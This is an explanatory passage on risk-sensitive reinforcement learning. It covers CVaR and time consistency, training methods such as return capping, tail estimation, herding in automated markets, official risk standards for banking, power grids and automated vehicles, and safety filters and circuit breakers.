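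This makes the agent's caution depend on its earlier results. Once its losses have passed $\eta$, each further unit of loss counts equally and the agent becomes risk-neutral. Moghimi and Ku (2026) explain in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* that after good results, only large losses count, and the agent becomes more cautious. That may suit a trader protecting a year's profit, but a car shouldn't take more risks at the next junction because of losses earlier in the day.

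The other repair is a nested measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the step after it:

$$\rho_1\big(c_1 + \rho_2(c_2 + \rho_3(c_3 + \dots))\big).$$

In the morning, the storm operator now plans to disconnect customers, and the operator still wants to do so when the storm arrives. Under standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has this recursive form, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026).

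The drawback is that the caution compounds. If each of ten hours carries an independent 5% chance of losing 1, the 95% CVaR of the total loss is about 2.3, but the nested CVaR is 10. A loss of 10 requires a loss in every hour, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Nested CVaR also doesn't guarantee a consistent plan. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives an example in which a plan is optimal overall but wasteful in a branch that never affects the tail.

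Entropic risk avoids the conflict because it scores losses with an exponential, so a past loss multiplies the score of every remaining option by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. With a parameter of 0.01, the storm operator chooses to wait both in the morning and during the storm, and with 0.1 the operator chooses to disconnect both times. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) uses entropic risk for this reason.

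*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) cites a theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer on risk measures that depend only on the distribution of losses. Under mild conditions, the time-consistent ones are all entropic, and of these, only the average and the worst case are coherent. A designer who chooses any other entropic measure therefore gives up the rule that doubling a position doubles its risk. The risk-aversion parameter also depends on the unit of account, so switching from euros to cents makes an agent far more cautious unless the designer divides the parameter by 100.

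Many distributional agents choose the action with the best CVaR of future results in each state. *Distributional Deep Hedging* shows that this optimises neither the CVaR of the total nor, in general, any other objective that one could state. The critic in the microgrid study also computed CVaR separately in each state, over the worst tenth of results. The study's agents shed less load in the tests, but this doesn't show that they minimised the CVaR of a week's total.

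### Learning from one episode in twenty

Standard CVaR training learns only from the worst episodes in each batch, so at the 95% level it discards 19 out of 20.

The discarded episodes may include the best strategies. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step and, early in training, fails to find the exit in 90% of episodes, scoring −100 each time. The worst 5% of episodes then all score −100, so they provide no signal for improving, and the agent ignores its successes because they lie outside the tail. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and proves that the chance of avoiding it shrinks exponentially as the block of identical bad results extends further beyond the tail.

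*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but caps its score. In one of the paper's mazes, the exit is worth 10 points. A 6-step path passes a guard who adds a random amount to the score, with mean zero and standard deviation 30, and a 14-step path avoids the guard. The short path averages 4 and the long one always scores −4. If all scores are capped at −4, the long path still scores −4, but the short path's average falls to about −12 because the cap lowers its high scores and leaves its low ones unchanged. Maximising the average capped score therefore leads to the safe path.

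Mead and colleagues prove that capping gives the best CVaR policy if the cap equals that policy's VaR. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the program estimates it during training. In a harder maze at the 95% level, capping found the safe path in all six runs. A version of PPO that learned only from the worst 5% of episodes found it in two, and the standard method never reached the exit. The results depended strongly on the lowest cap the researchers allowed.

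In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) had less success with capping. In their maze, an agent trained with capping learned to reach the exit but did not always take the safe path. Their own method adds a second training signal based on VaR at many levels within the tail, which an agent can learn step by step from every episode. Agents trained this way found the safe path reliably and did best in two control tasks, but Luo and Delage haven't proved that the method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

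Other remedies depend on the problem. Training can focus on the average first and gradually shift towards the tail, but the agent may get stuck on the risk-neutral strategy. Dangerous episodes can be generated more often in a simulator, but not in a live market. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) blends a risk-neutral policy with a cautious one, which helps mainly where the two usually agree. The simplest remedy is to give the average a small weight in the objective. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) shows that pure CVaR produces exact ties between plans, and that adding this weight restores a signal to learn from. The energy studies that mix CVaR with average profit already do this.

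At more extreme levels, even a large simulation contains few relevant cases. With 50,000 price paths, only 50 belong to the worst 0.1%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a curve to a larger group of bad outcomes and extend it into the extreme tail. Suppose 2% of losses exceed 10, by 5 on average, and the tail is exponential. The 99.9% CVaR is then

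$$10 + 5\Big(1 + \ln\frac{0.02}{0.001}\Big) \approx 30,$$

and the estimate draws on 20 times as many losses as the worst 0.1% alone.

Two option-hedging agents trained on the same simulated prices, one with this method and one with ordinary CVaR, performed about equally well on typical paths. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, the new method reduced the average hedging loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114 to 84. This is direct evidence that better tail estimates can reduce severe losses, but the test paths came from the same simulated market as the training paths. Extending a curve also assumes that the worst events resemble the moderately bad ones. For example, a curve fitted to ordinary plant outages in Texas would not have accounted for a failure of the gas supply.

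Testing has the same problem as training. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers who can run parts of a simulation separately spend a fixed budget on the parts whose uncertainty affects CVaR most.

Learning takes more data as the number of agents grows. If each agent has 100 combinations of situation and action, a single learner that controls three agents has to estimate values for a million combinations. In a master's thesis, *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Cheng found that such a learner met a CVaR constraint with one or two agents but stalled in every run with three.

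### Two markets with the same risk figures

Better estimates of a tail don't help if two very different markets have the same tail. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that this can happen. The model's return in each period is

$$r_t = \beta D_{t-1} + \eta_t,$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is +1 if the last return was positive and −1 if it was negative, and $\eta_t$ is the effect of news. Herd-followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, while arbitrageurs do the opposite. If herd-followers dominate, $\beta$ is positive, and if arbitrageurs dominate, it is negative.

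The theorem assumes that news is independent from one period to the next and always has the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric around zero. It also assumes that traders react only to the direction of the last return, and that their orders move the price in proportion to order size.

The usual figures can't distinguish the two markets. Rises and falls are equally likely, so the return is news plus $\beta$ half the time and news minus $\beta$ the other half. Changing the sign of $\beta$ swaps the two halves and leaves the distribution the same. Volatility, VaR, expected shortfall and the frequency of large falls depend only on that distribution, so they are the same in both markets. Trading volume is also the same if the two groups are equally large.

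The order of the returns is different, though. Call a period stressed if the return is below $-c$. After a stressed period, herd-followers sell, so the next return is news minus $\beta$. The chance that it is stressed too is

$$p = G\Big(\frac{\beta-c}{s}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the scale of the news and $G$ is its distribution function at scale 1. This chance is the same however long the stress has lasted, so the average bout lasts $1/(1-p)$ periods. With normally distributed news, $\beta = s$ and $c = 0$, $p$ is 84% and a bout lasts 6.3 periods. If arbitrageurs are equally dominant, $p$ is 16% and a bout lasts 1.2 periods.

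When $c = 0$, every fall in price counts as stress, even a small one. If only falls larger than $s$ count, the averages are 2.0 and 1.02 periods. The theorem still holds, but the figures for $c = 0$ describe runs of falling prices, and most of those falls need not be severe.

Statistics that use the order of returns can distinguish the markets. In the example, a return has the same sign as the one before it 84% of the time under herding and 16% under arbitrage. The correlation between successive returns is about 0.58 under herding and −0.58 under arbitrage, so volatility over two periods is nearly twice as high under herding. Multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days, a common shortcut, loses this information.

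Aldridge also shows how much data a simple count of repeated signs needs. To identify the sign of $\beta$ with an error probability of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$9\Big(\frac{s}{\beta}\Big)^2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

observations. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $s$ and $\delta$ is 5%, that is about 2,700, or less than four months of hourly returns in a market that never closes. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

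The assumption about news fails in real markets because turbulent periods come in clusters. Aldridge's hourly data for three cryptocurrencies showed no clear sign of herding or arbitrage overall, yet large falls came in clusters. A supervisor would have to correct for changing volatility before attributing long periods of stress to herding.

A herd-follower's record can also look reassuring. In the model, a trader who sells half of a full position after each fall never suffers more than two stressed periods in a row, but the selling prolongs the market's stress. In one simulation, learning agents could follow the herd, bet against it or stay out. When 40% followed it at the start, 98% did by the end, and runs of falling prices became 37% longer. A uniform trading fee can drive such agents out of the market but can't make anyone bet against the herd, whereas paying market makers to take the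 other side can.

### What official rules measure

| Activity | Loss that matters | Who bears it | Researchers' usual measure | Official measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Large losses and forced selling | The firm, its creditors and other investors | CVaR, or variance for market makers | Expected shortfall at 97.5% |
| Selling electricity | Buying missing energy at a high price | The producer, and buyers through higher prices | CVaR mixed with average profit | A charge for missing energy, which is a price |
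| Supplying electricity | Long, widespread outages | Customers | CVaR of costs or of energy cut off | Expected days or hours of shortage |
| Driving | Deaths and serious injuries | Passengers and other road users | Entropic risk, chance constraints or CVaR | A safety case, often with a human driver as the benchmark |

Banking rules are closest to the research. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published new capital rules for trading in 2016 and revised them in 2019. They replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, although the US and the EU have both postponed applying them. The change makes almost no difference for normally distributed losses, because the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change does matter for a trading desk that usually gains 10 but loses 500 with probability 0.9%. The desk's 99% VaR is a gain of 10, while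 its 97.5% expected shortfall is a loss of about 174. The committee kept VaR for checking banks' models against actual results, because supervisors can count the days on which losses exceed it.

Expected shortfall still measures one bank at a time, so it can't show whether ten banks will sell together. Aldridge's theorem means that a one-period figure for the whole market could miss herding too. Kohli's measure of the five-day fall caused by AI agents is better suited to detecting herding because it covers the whole market over several days.

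Electricity standards mostly limit how often shortages occur, regardless of their size. North American planners have traditionally aimed for no more than one day of shortage in ten years, and Great Britain's standard is an average of three hours a year. Such measures have the same weakness as VaR in the bond example. Suppose a town needs 100 MW and can rely on either one 100 MW plant that fails 4% of the time or two independent 50 MW plants that each fail 4% of the time. The single plant causes shortages about half as often, so it scores better on these measures, but it blacks out the whole town 25 times as often.

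An average can also hide how long outages last. A 70-hour emergency like the one in Texas would fit within an average of three hours a year if it happened once every 24 years. In 2024 Texas adopted a standard that limits the length and size of outages as well as their frequency. Australia limits expected unserved energy to 0.002% of demand, which accounts for size but is still an average. Reporting the CVaR of energy cut off, as the microgrid study did, would add information about the worst years.

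Rules for automated vehicles rely less on any single number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover but doesn't prescribe a risk measure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. EU rules from 2022 suggest an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 30 miles per hour, this is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of the US rate. All three allow evidence about tail risk, but besides a good CVaR in simulation, a safety case would have to cover failures such as a car losing track of a pedestrian underneath it.

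### Objectives, hard limits and circuit breakers

A risk-sensitive objective weighs danger against reward. This suits decisions where some risk is unavoidable, such as how much to hedge, how much wind power to promise or which gap in traffic to take. A hard limit forbids an action whatever the reward. This is better when a designer can define the forbidden action precisely and obeying the limit has little downside, as when a car must wait for a stopped school bus.

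Limits also protect against losses that training has never produced. Suppose an agent bets 1 on a coin toss and doubles the bet after each loss, stopping after a win or ten losses. It ends 99.9% of rounds with a gain of 1 and the rest with a loss of 1,023. Until the agent experiences the large loss in training, doubling looks like a sure profit under every risk measure. Pérez Mendoza and Godin capped their agent's leverage to prevent this kind of strategy, and such a cap limits losses even if the agent has learned the wrong odds.

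Whatever the objective, an agent can only choose among behaviours it is able to find. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard methods that limit average cost in simulated navigation among hazards. In the worst 10% of episodes, costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and most methods also exceeded the budget on average. On one of these tasks, the researchers tried stronger constraints, some based on CVaR. The agents lost almost all their reward before the tail came within the budget.

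The results were better on four tasks where the only danger was moving too fast. A CVaR method kept the tail within the budget in every run on three of them, and a version of it that penalised average cost instead of CVaR did so on two of those three. However, one standard method that limits average cost exceeded the budget in at least one run on two of the four tasks, and another did so on all four. Safe behaviour with a high reward was common in these tasks but rare in navigation. Where it is rare, a designer may have to make the task easier, for example by lowering speeds or choosing simpler streets.

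A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a limit. The filter needs an accurate model and has to act while a safe option remains. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a half-second delay needs 35 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road that halves its braking, it needs 60 metres, so a filter that assumes a dry road would intervene 25 metres too late. A cautious objective can help by keeping the car away from situations where the filter has to intervene. Tail-Safe combines a filter with such an objective, based on CVaR.

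Circuit breakers act on the whole system, so they can respond to dangers that no single agent can detect. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020. A halt gives buyers time to return, but it can't prevent the initial fall, and traders may rush to sell before the halt begins. Halts work best for sudden falls driven by the trading itself, like those in Wang and Saxena's simulations. If bad news has lowered the true value of shares, a halt only delays the fall.

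A breaker also needs a safe default. A stock exchange can stop trading for a while with modest harm. In an emergency, a grid operator disconnects customers, which saves the network but can kill people if it lasts for days in freezing weather. A car usually stops or pulls over, but in San Francisco pulling over injured the pedestrian a second time.
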